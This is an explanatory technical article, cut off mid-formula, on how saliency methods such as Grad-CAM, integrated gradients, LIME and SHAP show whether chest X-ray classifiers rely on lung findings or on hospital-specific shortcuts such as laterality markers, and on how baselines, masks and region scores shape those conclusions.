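# Saliency maps as evidence of whether a medical image classifier uses the lungs or confounding regions

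## Chest radiographs, shortcuts and the question asked of a saliency map

A saliency map, also called an attribution map or heatmap, is an image that gives each location in another image a number for its influence on a classifier's output. Papers usually print it as a coloured overlay on the original. A classifier here is a neural network that has learned from labelled examples to distinguish, for example, chest X-rays with pneumonia from those without it. Researchers compute saliency maps largely because a network can score well by relying on features that aren't signs of disease. If most of the sick patients in the training data came from one hospital, anything that identifies that hospital, including lettering in a corner of the image, will help to predict the disease.

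A map that falls on the lungs seems to clear the classifier of this suspicion, and a map that falls on the lettering seems to confirm it. Neither inference is safe as it stands. "Attention to the lungs" is shorthand for the share of a map that falls on them, and a large share is compatible with several quite different things going on inside the network. (The attention weights inside a transformer, one type of neural network, are a separate quantity.)

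### What a frontal chest X-ray shows

An X-ray image records how much radiation passed through the body. Air lets most of it through and appears dark, bone and metal stop much of it and appear white, and soft tissue and fluid fall in between. In a frontal view, the lungs therefore appear as two large dark areas, called the lung fields, on either side of the spine. The heart is the pale shape between them, mostly on the patient's left, which is the right side of the image. The diaphragm, the main breathing muscle, forms two domes below the lungs. The sharp notch where the outer edge of each dome meets the ribs is called the costophrenic angle. The clavicles, or collarbones, cross the top of the lung fields.

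Pneumonia can show as patchy white areas in the lungs. The appearance of pleural effusion, which is fluid between the lung and the chest wall, depends on the patient's position. Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019) explain in *PadChest* that the fluid gathers at the bottom and climbs the chest wall in a curve when the patient is standing, but makes that whole side of the chest look paler, with no curve, when the patient is lying down. The X-ray beam passes from back to front in a PA view, usually through a patient who can stand, and from front to back in an AP view, often because the patient is in bed and is imaged with a portable machine. The heart lies near the front of the chest, so an AP view enlarges its shadow, and a reader who overlooks the view may wrongly diagnose an enlarged heart.

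Much of a chest radiograph is not lung. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, used a segmentation network to outline the organs in four large collections. The two lungs together covered about 26% of the average image in one American collection and 33% in a Spanish one. The rest of the image shows the heart, abdomen, shoulders and the empty border around the body. A laterality marker, the letter or token that shows the patient's left or right side, usually appears near the border, often with printed text. Tubes, drains, pacemakers and wires can appear anywhere in the image, including over the lungs. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, count support devices in 56% of the examinations in their training set.

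### What a classifier outputs, and how researchers score it

The networks that Irvin and colleagues trained are typical. Each takes an X-ray and returns a probability for each of 14 observations, including pneumonia, pleural effusion, an enlarged heart and support devices. Training adjusts the network's weights until these probabilities fit the labels. Each label applies to the whole image and doesn't mark where the disease is, so the network can use any feature that correlates with the label.

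The usual score is the AUROC, the share of all pairs of one ill and one healthy patient in which the classifier gives the ill patient the higher output, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the outputs matters, so a classifier whose probabilities are all far too high can still have an excellent AUROC.

The meaning of a classifier's test score depends on where the test images come from. An internal test uses held-out images from the same source as the training data, while an external test uses images from another source. Any quirk of the training hospital's images that correlates with disease also appears in the internal test, so a network that exploits it scores higher there.

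Five public collections recur in this research. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) describes the earliest, which came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and had eight disease labels. The version now in general use, ChestX-ray14, has 14 labels and slightly more images. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes the largest, gathered from patients who came to one emergency department. *VinDr-CXR* (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2022) describes a much smaller set. Radiologists drew boxes around the abnormalities in its images, which makes it useful for checking which regions a saliency map highlights.

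| Data set | Origin | Years | Images | Patients | Source of the labels | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | 1992–2015 | 112,120 | 30,805 | Program reading the reports | Wang and colleagues; counts from Bustos and colleagues |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California | 2002–2017 | 224,316 | 65,240 | Program reading the reports | Irvin and colleagues |
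| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | 2011–2016 | 377,110 | 65,379 | Program reading the reports | Johnson and colleagues |
| PadChest | Hospital San Juan, Alicante, Spain | 2009–2017 | more than 160,000 | about 67,000 | Physicians for 27% of reports, a program for the rest | Bustos and colleagues |
| VinDr-CXR | Two hospitals in Hanoi, Vietnam | 2018–2020 | 18,000 | no patient identifiers | Radiologists | Nguyen and colleagues |

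These collections are still standard. In 2026, *RoentMod*, a study of shortcuts in chest X-ray models, used MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* used VinDr-CXR.

The public chest radiograph collections are large, but their labels are imprecise. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, asked two radiologists to review 120 images each from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, drawn evenly from six classes. Each radiologist agreed with the public label in only 49% to 59% of cases. These figures are not overall error rates, because even sampling gives rare and difficult findings more weight than they have in the full collections. But with this much disagreement, the label "pneumonia" may be applied to different kinds of patients in different collections.

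### How an image reveals its hospital

Text is the most obvious trace of an image's source. Johnson and colleagues explain that X-ray machines often write annotations into the pixels, so nobody can separate them from the image later. Their software blacked out names and dates but kept the orientation text, so some MIMIC-CXR images have black boxes, and some still show where in the hospital the patient was, such as "MICU" for an intensive care unit. Nguyen and colleagues removed all text from their images. The missing text presumably also identifies the source when these images are mixed with others that still have text.

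The mix of views also differs. A third of the MIMIC-CXR images come from portable AP examinations, whereas VinDr-CXR holds only PA views. Technicians differ in how they position patients and how tightly they crop the picture. Such differences can help a network recognize where an image came from. When Dack and Dai reduced each X-ray to thin white outlines of its organs on black, a network could still identify which of four collections it came from with 89% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing.

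Datasets also differ in how their pixel values were processed. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) applied histogram equalisation to every image before release, which redistributes the grey levels so that each occurs about equally often. Wang and colleagues instead rescaled their images using the default display settings stored in each file and shrank them to 1024 by 1024 pixels. Such differences can be visible to the eye. *Debiasing pipeline improves deep learning model generalization* (2022) reports that two collections used in lung nodule research were easy to tell apart by brightness and contrast until equalisation evened them out.

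A confounding region is a part of the image, such as a border or text marker, whose appearance varies with hospital, scanner or positioning, and therefore with the label. The term "shortcut" is broader and covers any feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. Many shortcuts are in confounding regions, but a chest drain lies across the lung, and the grain left by a particular scanner covers the whole image. Checking only the borders for shortcuts will miss both.

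### Why recognising the hospital pays

Suppose a test set pools X-rays from two hospitals. Hospital A supplies 100 images, 40 of which show pneumonia. Hospital B supplies 550, 10 of which show it. A classifier that uses the marker in the corner of each image instead of the lungs outputs 0.40 for every image from A and 0.02 for every image from B.

There are 50 ill patients and 600 healthy ones, hence 30,000 pairs. In 40 × 540 = 21,600 of them the ill patient is from A and the healthy one from B, and the classifier ranks them correctly. In 10 × 60 = 600 it is the other way round and the classifier is wrong. The remaining 7,800 pairs come from a single hospital, tie, and count half. The AUROC is (21,600 + 3,900) / 30,000 = 0.85. In general, if *p* is the share of the ill who come from A and *q* the share of the healthy who do, this classifier scores

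AUROC = ½ + (*p* − *q*) / 2,

which here is ½ + (0.8 − 0.1) / 2. The formula contains nothing about lungs. The advantage disappears when the disease is equally common at both hospitals, since *p* then equals *q*, and within either hospital alone the score is 0.5. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, had real data of nearly this shape, in which ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

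Real classifiers seldom rely on the hospital marker alone. Suppose the same network also reads the lungs moderately well, so that it orders three quarters of the same-hospital pairs correctly, while the hospital still decides every mixed pair. Its AUROC on the pooled test rises to 0.915. At a third hospital, where the marker means nothing, the network could use only its reading of the lungs, and its AUROC would be about 0.75. Researchers hope a saliency map can reveal this difference, which the internal test alone would not show.

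### From a map to a conclusion

Maps of real networks are often mixed too. In the post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, one of the authors of the pneumonia study shows a map for a patient with an enlarged heart. It marks the heart, as it should, and also the word "PORTABLE" and the laterality marker. It is natural to conclude that the network partly relies on the type of scanner and will do worse elsewhere. That conclusion takes four steps:

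1. The method marks a region.
2. The region really changes the output: with different content there, the network would give a different answer.
3. What the network takes from the region is disease, or it is a shortcut.
4. The network will hold up at other hospitals, or it will fail there.

Each of these can fail even if the others hold. The marking may be too coarse to identify the region. The maps in the post divide the whole X-ray into a 7 by 7 grid, and each square draws on an area wider than itself, so a high value near the edge of a lung may come from the lung tissue or from something beside it.

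A map can also mark a region that the output does not depend on, or depends on only when nothing else carries the same information. The second case is plausible for hospital recognition. Dack and Dai cropped their images to the lungs and put black patches over the two upper corners, where most markers sit, and their best network still identified the collection with 99% accuracy. Larger patches made almost no difference. A map might well highlight a marker that such a network does not need, because so many other cues are available.

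A saliency map that falls on the lungs does not establish that a network is detecting disease, and Dack and Dai provide a counterexample. They blacked out everything except the heart, the lungs and the large vessels around them, and again trained networks to name the collection each image came from. The best reached 99%, and maps made with Grad-CAM, a common method for computing saliency, fell mainly on the lungs, although the task had no disease labels. Differences in how ill the collections' patients are may have helped a little, but they cannot explain 99%, because the same diseases, and many images without any, occur in all four collections. The scrambling experiments suggest that texture and grey values carry much of the information. Cutting the images into patches and shuffling them breaks up the anatomy but keeps the fine texture, and the network still scored 96%. Shuffling every pixel,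 which leaves only the set of grey values, lowered the score to 58%, still more than twice chance. Dack and Dai judged the maps by eye and print only a few of them, so how much of the attention fell on the lungs remains unmeasured. Those few are still enough to show that a map on the lungs is compatible with a network that detects the hospital's image processing in lung tissue.

The presence of a shortcut also doesn't determine how well a network will perform at other hospitals. Doctors everywhere order portable X-rays for patients too sick to leave their beds, so, as the post points out, a network that has learned to associate portable machines with pneumonia would probably keep that advantage at a new hospital. It could pass an external test and still have little clinical use, because the doctor who ordered the portable X-ray already knew the patient was very ill.

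Failure at a new hospital is equally hard to trace to a cause. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network on PadChest and averaged its AUROC over six labels: 0.944 on the internal test, 0.814 on ChestX-ray14 and 0.646 on CheXpert. They used only PA views, so a different mix of views cannot explain the drop. The network may have relied on shortcuts that no longer worked on the new images. But a network that had learned only true signs of disease could also lose accuracy on images with unfamiliar grey levels, or appear to lose it because the new collection's labels are wrong or mean something different.

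## How a saliency map is computed and scored by region

To arrive at a statement such as "62% of the network's attention falls on the chest", researchers compute a saliency map and then add up its values inside an outline of the chest. They can choose from several formulas for each step. The choice matters most where the X-ray is black, because some formulas always assign zero attention to a black border, while others easily assign it some.

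In the formulas below, *x* is the image and *x*ᵢ is the brightness of pixel *i*. The class score *z* is the number the network computes for one finding, such as pneumonia, before converting it into a probability.

### Input gradients and integrated gradients

In a linear classifier the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the weights of that linear function as a saliency map. They are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels:

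*G*ᵢ = |∂*z* / ∂*x*ᵢ|

This map, the input gradient, requires a single backward pass through the network. A high value means that changing the pixel slightly would change the score a lot, not that the pixel produced the score. For example, an empty corner can have a high gradient because lettering there would change the score.

The opposite error happens when the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which climbs from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although *x* is the only reason that the output is 1 and not 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline image *x*′ that stands for the absence of any evidence, blends it step by step into the real image, and collects the gradients along the way:

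IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*z*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα

In practice, 20 to 300 blended images are enough to approximate the integral. The values over all pixels add up to *z*(*x*) − *z*(*x*′), a property called completeness, so each value is one pixel's share of the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. Because of the factor in front of the integral, a pixel with the same brightness as the baseline gets a value of exactly zero, however much the network depends on it.

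### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

The other large family of methods works on the network's internal grid instead of on pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier produces a stack of *K* feature maps. Each is a small grid, *H* cells high and *W* wide, whose values *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) record how strongly pattern *k* is present at each location. Many networks then do only two more things: they average each feature map over the grid (global average pooling), and they take a weighted sum of the averages and add a constant, the bias *b*:

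*z* = *b* + Σₖ *w*ₖ × (1/*HW*) Σᵢⱼ *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, noticed that one can swap the two sums. Weighting the feature maps first and leaving the averaging for later gives the class activation map (CAM), which has one value per cell:

*M*(*i*, *j*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

Adding up *M* over the grid undoes the average, and comparison with the formula for *z* gives

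Σᵢⱼ *M*(*i*, *j*) = *HW*(*z* − *b*).

The map's total is the class score minus its bias, times the number of locations. (Zhou and colleagues pool by summing and set the bias to zero, so their map adds up to the score itself.)

CAM needs this particular ending. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended it to other networks by replacing the weights *w*ₖ with averaged gradients and keeping only the positive part of the result:

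αₖ = (1/*HW*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*z* / ∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

*L*(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*))

If the network does end in average pooling and a linear layer, the gradient follows directly from the formula for *z*. Raising *A*ₖ by one unit in a single cell raises the average by 1/*HW* and the score by *w*ₖ/*HW*, whichever cell it is. So αₖ = *w*ₖ/*HW*, and

*L*(*i*, *j*) = max(0, *M*(*i*, *j*)) / *HW*.

Grad-CAM is then the positive part of the class activation map, divided by a constant. Selvaraju and colleagues write αₖ = *w*ₖ, omitting the constant, which changes no share or ranking. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, checked the identity on eight radiographs and found the two maps differed by at most 0.000015, where the peak value was 31.

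An example on a two-by-two grid shows what the positive part leaves out. It has two feature maps, with weights *w*₁ = 2 and *w*₂ = −1, and a bias of −1.

| Cell | *A*₁ | *A*₂ | *M* = 2*A*₁ − *A*₂ | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left: laterality marker | 3 | 0 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Top right: healthy lung | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Bottom left: heart | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Bottom right: lung with a white patch | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |

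The feature maps average 1.5 and 1, so *z* = 2 × 1.5 − 1 − 1 = 1. The class activation map adds up to 8, which is 4 × (1 − (−1)), as the identity requires. The Grad-CAM values add up to 2.5, with 60% in the marker and 30% in the two lung cells. The healthy lung lowered the score by half a point, but its Grad-CAM value is zero. A network that uses clear lung as evidence against pneumonia can therefore appear not to use that lung at all.

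For Chapagai and colleagues, the identity means that the map shows, location by location, the same evidence that is summed to give the score, so it is not an independent check on the decision. The map does add information about where the evidence lies, since a score of 1 could come from the marker or from the lung. It does not include the bias. If extra layers follow the pooling, αₖ varies from image to image and the map's total no longer equals *HW*(*z* − *b*).

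Standard transformers have no pooling step, so the identity does not hold for them and "Grad-CAM" is less well defined. These networks divide the image into square patches and exchange information between them in a series of blocks. Often only a separate summary token feeds the output. Chapagai and colleagues take the patch values just before the last exchange, while Shahi and Bagale (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays*, take them after it. After the last exchange, a patch can no longer influence the summary token, so its gradient is zero unless the output layer also takes the patches as direct input. Maps labeled "Grad-CAM" in two papers may therefore measure different things, even for the same transformer.

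### The coarse grid at the edge of the lung

Chapagai and colleagues use a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, on images of 320 by 320 pixels. Its last feature maps have 10 by 10 cells, so each cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The printed heatmap looks smooth only because software interpolates between the 100 values.

Interpolation alone moves attention across the edge of the lung. The usual bilinear method spreads a cell's value up to 32 pixels to each side of its centre, fading with distance. If the only active cell lies just outside the lung and touches its edge, so that its centre is 16 pixels away, one eighth of its attention lands inside the lung. The network adds further blur, because each cell draws on an area wider than its own square. This spread affects diseases at the edge of the lung, such as pleural effusion in the costophrenic angle, as well as markers or wires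 just beside the chest.

A finer grid can improve localisation. Working with photographs, Zhou and colleagues attributed the GoogLeNet network's poor localisation to its 7 by 7 grid. They also tested a version with some late layers removed and a 14 by 14 grid. The share of images in which none of the top five guesses had both the right class and a good enough box fell from 49% to 43%, though this version classified slightly worse.

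### Occlusion, LIME and SHAP

The remaining methods treat the network as a closed box: they change the image and watch the output. Occlusion, which *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced for these networks, covers one part of the image at a time. If *x*₍ⱼ₎ is the image with patch *j* covered, the value for the patch is

*O*ⱼ = *z*(*x*) − *z*(*x*₍ⱼ₎).

In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), Viviano, Simpson and colleagues divide each chest X-ray into a 15 by 15 grid, set one square at a time to zero, and record how much the network's output changes. This takes 225 extra runs of the network per image, whereas Grad-CAM needs one run and part of a backward pass.

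LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) hides many parts at once. It first divides the image into superpixels, irregular patches of similar brightness, then makes many copies of the image in which a random selection of superpixels is blank, and fits a linear model to the network's outputs *f*. If *s*ₙⱼ is 1 when superpixel *j* is visible in copy *n* and 0 when it is hidden, LIME chooses the weights β that minimise

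Σₙ πₙ [*f*(*x*ₙ) − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼ *s*ₙⱼ]²,

where πₙ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The map shows βⱼ, the average effect of making superpixel *j* visible. Chapagai and colleagues use 1,000 copies per explanation and replace the hidden superpixels with zero.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) takes its rule from the theory of how to divide a joint cost fairly. Imagine switching the features of an image from "absent" to "present" one after another, in some order, and crediting each feature with the change in score at its turn. The Shapley value is the average credit over all *n*! possible orders:

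φⱼ = (1/*n*!) Σ over orders [*z*(features before *j*, and *j*) − *z*(features before *j*)]

Nobody can compute this sum for an image with 10,000 pixels, so software approximates it. Chapagai and colleagues use expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines, in their case 50 other radiographs from the training hospital. Both LIME and SHAP were still slow, so the team ran them on at most 500 radiographs per site.

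Two sound methods can assign credit differently for the same network. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients credits the whole output to the first input, because it is the smaller one at every step of the blend from baseline to input. The Shapley rule gives each input half, because the output rises only when the second of the two is switched on, whichever that is. A network that predicts pneumonia only when it detects both a white patch and a sign of a portable machine behaves much like this function, so the share of credit given to the lung will depend on the method.

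### What the baseline does to a dark border

All of these methods except the input gradient and the two activation maps need a way to represent missing image content. No choice is neutral in an X-ray, because black means air and white means bone or metal.

| Method | What stands for "nothing there" | What happens at a black border |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Not needed | Can be high even if the border is empty |
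| Integrated gradients | A whole baseline image | Exactly zero with a black baseline; can be high with a white one |
| CAM and Grad-CAM | Not needed | Can be high, because black pixels may still activate a feature map |
| Occlusion | The colour of the patch | Zero with a black patch; a grey patch adds an object |
| LIME | The colour of hidden superpixels | Near zero with black; a grey filling adds an object |
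| SHAP with expected gradients | A set of other X-rays | Can be high where the other X-rays show tissue or text |

A classifier might learn that images from the hospital with more pneumonia have a black strip at the side. Suppose its score is 0.9 − 0.6*s* with everything else held fixed, where *s* is the brightness of the strip, from 0 for black to 1 for white. In an image with a black strip, integrated gradients with a black baseline gives the strip an attribution of (0 − 0) × (−0.6) = 0. A mid-grey baseline (0.5) gives it 0.3, and a white one gives it 0.6. The classifier uses the strip in every case, but the map made with the black baseline doesn't show this. A white baseline hides the use of white lettering in the same way.

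A baseline can also hide the disease if the diseased area has the same pixel value. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out that any constant baseline makes one pixel value unimportant by definition, and proposes expected gradients for that reason. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects a black baseline for photographs of skin cancer because a dark melanoma would get almost no attribution. A pneumothorax poses a similar problem in chest X-rays because the air between the lung and the chest wall looks black.

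Papers often describe the baseline or filling only as "zero", but the colour this represents depends on how the images were preprocessed. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the average image from their training images, so zero meant the average image. Chapagai and colleagues scale the transformer's inputs to run from −1 to 1, so a zero is black if inserted before scaling and mid-grey if inserted afterwards.

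Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, tested how the baseline affects integrated gradients by changing only the baseline and keeping the classifier and images fixed. On chest X-rays, the share of attention outside the outline of the disease was 94% with random noise, 92% with black, 90% with white and 87% with a blurred copy of the image. The difference was larger on brain scans, 65% with black and 84% with white, probably partly because the head is surrounded by black, which gets no attribution when the baseline is also black.

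Geiger and colleagues propose having a generative model draw a healthy version of the same patient's X-ray and using that as the baseline. On chest X-rays, this lowered the share of attention outside the disease to 85% at best. The method is sensible for finding disease but has a serious drawback for finding shortcuts. If the healthy version differs from the original only at the disease, every other pixel has *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ = 0 and gets no attention, including the pixels of a laterality marker on which the network relies. Geiger and colleagues prove that the ideal baseline concentrates attention in this way and present it as a merit, but their definition of that baseline also requires the network to give it a neutral score. A network that relies on the marker could still give the healthy version a high score, so a high score is the sign to look for.

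Expected gradients has a related limit because it compares the explained X-ray with reference X-rays. A marker that appears identically in the same place in all of them receives no attribution. If the references come from a different hospital than the explained X-ray, differences in framing and text can themselves receive attribution.

### Turning a map into a number for a region

The simplest region score is the share of the map's total that falls inside a region mask, an outline of the lungs, the chest or a lesion. Geiger and colleagues report the share outside the mask instead. A share only makes sense if no values are negative, so researchers either drop the negative values, as Chapagai and colleagues do, or take absolute values. In the two-by-two example above, the lung cells hold 30% of the positive total but 42% (5 of 12 units) of the absolute total.

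A share also depends on how much of the image the region covers. The lungs fill a larger part of the average image in some collections than in others, and there even a map spread evenly over the whole image would seem to show more attention to them. Chapagai and colleagues correct for this with a score they call anatomical enrichment:

*E* = (share of the map inside the region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

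*E* is a region's share of the saliency divided by its share of the image area, so an even map scores 1. Suppose the chest holds 62% of the saliency. If it covers 40% of the image, *E* is 0.62 / 0.40 = 1.55, which shows clear concentration on the chest. If another hospital crops its X-rays more tightly and the chest covers 55% of the image, the same 62% gives an *E* of 1.13, only slightly above the score for an even map.

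The correction is incomplete because *E* cannot exceed 1 divided by the region's share of the image, which is 2.5 in the loosely framed image and 1.82 in the tightly framed one. A network whose attention falls entirely on the chest will therefore score differently at the two hospitals. Padding also affects *E*. Software built for square images often pads rectangular ones with black. If the tightly framed image has sides in the ratio 4 to 5, padding reduces the chest from 55% of the picture to 44%. If the padding attracts no attention, the chest's share of attention stays at 62% and *E* rises from 1.13 to 1.41, even though the network's use of the chest has not changed.

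Another approach discards the values and keeps only their ranking. Viviano and colleagues smooth the gradient maps slightly, then mark as many of the highest pixels as the mask contains, and compute the intersection over union (IoU) of the marked pixels and the mask. If the mask has *n* pixels and *m* of the marked ones fall inside it,

IoU = *m* / (2*n* − *m*).

Because the two areas are equal, a broad map has no advantage over a narrow one. IoU is lower than the fraction of overlap, so an overlap of one half gives an IoU of only one third. The IoU expected by chance rises with the size of the mask. Pixels picked at random would score about 0.18 on lungs that cover 30% of the image, and 0.01 on a lesion that covers 2%. The pointing game is cruder, since its score depends only on whether the map's highest point lies inside the mask.

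Shahi and Bagale had no lung masks for their pneumonia images, so they devised a lung attention ratio. They keep the top 20% of Grad-CAM values and compute the share that falls inside a fixed outline. The outline is the same for every patient and excludes the image borders and the area below the diaphragm. It is easy to produce, but it will be wrong for any patient who is off-centre or unusually small in the frame. The ratio is also not divided by the outline's area, so a low value could be better or worse than an even spread would give.

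In Shahi and Bagale's results, the ratio for bacterial pneumonia ranged from 0.24 for ResNet-18 to 0.69 for MobileNet-V3, although all seven networks classified with 96% to 98% accuracy. In five of the seven, the ratio was lower for bacterial pneumonia than for normal X-rays. They conclude that the models attend mostly to clinically meaningful lung regions. This conclusion fits MobileNet-V3 much better than ResNet-18, which had over three quarters of its retained attention outside the outline.

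Scoring several regions side by side is useful for detecting shortcuts. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) computes the mean attention per pixel for each named segment of an image, ranks the segments, and averages over many images. The paper developed this method on photographs, with segments such as "eyes" or "watermark", but it would work equally well with lungs, heart, marker and border. Dividing a region's mean by the mean of the whole image gives its enrichment, *E*. The mean per pixel suits small regions because it accounts for their size. For example, a marker that covers 0.5% of an X-ray and holds 4% of the attention has an enrichment of 8.

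The tables group regions by name, so a marker is counted as a marker in whichever corner it appears. Averaging the maps by position would spread its score across those corners. Hinns and Martens warn that a single score means little by itself, because its size depends on the method, the data and the model, and they recommend comparing segments or models instead. They also average the scores before taking the absolute value. This ranks segments whose scores have a consistent sign above noisy ones, but a marker with positive scores for the disease on its strokes and negative scores on its background could average close to zero.

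### Where the masks come from

Drawing lungs by hand is too slow for collections of this size, so another neural network produces the masks. An ordinary segmentation network labels each pixel separately and can produce lungs with holes or stray islands. *Improving anatomical plausibility in medical image segmentation via hybrid graph neural networks* (Gaggion, Mansilla and colleagues, 2022) introduced HybridGNet to avoid this. Its convolutional layers process the image, and a second part of the network places linked points along the outline of each organ. Filling in the outline gives the mask.

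Gaggion, Mosquera and colleagues (2023), in *CheXmask*, trained HybridGNet on 911 images with lung outlines, 383 of which also had heart outlines. They then applied it to the frontal X-rays in the five large public collections, producing 657,566 sets of masks. These masks follow the expected shape of the lung even where disease has turned it white on the X-ray. Other masks cover only the air-filled parts of the lung, so a saliency map that fell exactly on the pneumonia would count as attention outside the lungs.

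The CheXmask team had no correct outlines to compare its many masks with, so it estimated their quality indirectly. The method treats an image's predicted mask as if it were correct, warps the image and mask onto the five most similar images that have known outlines, and measures how well the warped mask fits there, because a bad mask will fit badly. Fit is measured by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two areas and equals 1 for a perfect match. On masks of deliberately varied quality, this estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with the true Dice coefficient. The team advises users to discard masks with estimates below 0.7, which tended to come from images that did not belong in the dataset, such as side views with the wrong label and, in PadChest, an X-ray of a mobile phone.

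Two physicians also corrected the outlines in 250 images, 50 from each collection. The average Dice coefficient between the network's lung regions and the corrected ones was 0.95 to 0.98, depending on the collection and the physician. The physicians agreed with each other about as well, but they started from the network's points and moved those they thought wrong, which probably raises the agreement.

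The errors were largest around the heart and at the bottom of the lungs, where fluid gathers. The estimated mask quality was also lower in AP views, the usual ones for the sickest patients. So when lung attention differs between AP and PA images, some of the difference may come from the masks.

For these reasons, a broader region can be fairer than the lungs alone. Chapagai and colleagues draw the tightest convex outline around both lungs and the heart, extend it downwards by 4% of the image height at the outer edges to include the costophrenic angles, and widen it by 8 pixels on every side. The region then includes an enlarged heart and fluid that hides the lower edge of a lung, and small mask errors or blur from the 10 by 10 grid matter less. In their tests, the region contained on average 99% of the area that radiologists had marked as diseased in CheXpert, 98% in VinDr-CXR and 96% in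 ChestX-ray14.

They accepted 98.8% of the released masks for ChestX-ray14 and used the same network that had produced those masks to make new ones for the other two collections. The new masks agreed almost perfectly with those in CheXmask (Dice coefficient above 0.99), but because the same network produced both, this confirms only that the software ran correctly.

The broader region separates the chest from the corners and borders of the image, but it does not separate the lungs from the heart or from devices lying over them. A network that detects pneumothorax from the drain used to treat it would score as well on this region as one that detects the air itself.

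## Comparing maps between models trained on different data

An enrichment of 1.4 on the chest is hard to judge without a second network for comparison, because nobody knows what a network that relied only on signs of disease would score. Suppose one network is trained on images from a single hospital and another on images from two hospitals with very different pneumonia rates. If the second network's maps show lower enrichment on the chest, combining the hospitals' data is a plausible cause, provided that nothing else about the two sets of maps differs.

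### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Saliency maps from networks trained on different data have to be compared on the same test images. Chapagai and colleagues kept one trained DenseNet-121 and changed only the hospital that supplied the test images. On CheXpert images, enrichment fell for five of six findings, including a drop of 0.23 for an enlarged heart. Mapping each network on its own hospital's images would therefore mix the effect of the training data with the effect of the test images. Images from a third hospital are best, because those from either training hospital resemble the training data of only one network. If no third hospital is available, researchers can test both networks on images from both training hospitals and report the results for each hospital separately.

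Both networks should also have the same architecture and the same preprocessing in training and testing, because internal grid size and padding both change region scores. The choice of saliency method matters at least as much. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026) applied Grad-CAM and four related methods to one network and one X-ray showing an enlarged heart, and the five maps differed substantially in location and spread. This comparison used only one image, but training data cannot explain the differences because all five maps came from the same network.

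Comparisons of saliency maps between models depend on the choice of cases and target class, which is easy to overlook. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) used Grad-CAM to explain why a ResNet detected pneumothorax better than a DenseNet on MIMIC-CXR, although the DenseNet had done better on images from the training source. The DenseNet's maps concentrated on the upper right lung in 15 of its 18 confident correct detections and in all eight of its confident false alarms, while the ResNet's maps varied more. The paper concludes that the DenseNet had learned a typical position instead of the disease. That may be right, but each network's own confidence determined which cases entered the comparison, so the two sets of maps may not show the same patients.

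When the DenseNet confidently missed a pneumothorax, the maps highlighted the edges of the image, and the paper takes this to mean that the edges supported the answer "no pneumothorax". That interpretation holds only if the maps show evidence against the disease. A Grad-CAM map of the pneumothorax score shows only the regions that raised the score, so highlighted edges on such a map would be weak evidence *for* pneumothorax.

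The training sets should match in size and disease rate, unless one of these is the variable being studied. A network trained on 400 cases of a disease may have more diffuse maps than one trained on 1,600, even if neither uses a shortcut.

### Average maps and paired scores

The simplest summary is an average map, made by dividing each map by the sum of its values, so that no single image dominates, and then averaging the values at each position over the test images. Subtracting one network's average map from the other's shows where the two differ. This works only for features that appear in the same place across images, such as a dark strip along the border.

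Region scores have no such limit, and they can be paired. For each test image, one takes the difference between the two networks' enrichments:

*d* = *E*₁ − *E*₂ = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / *a*

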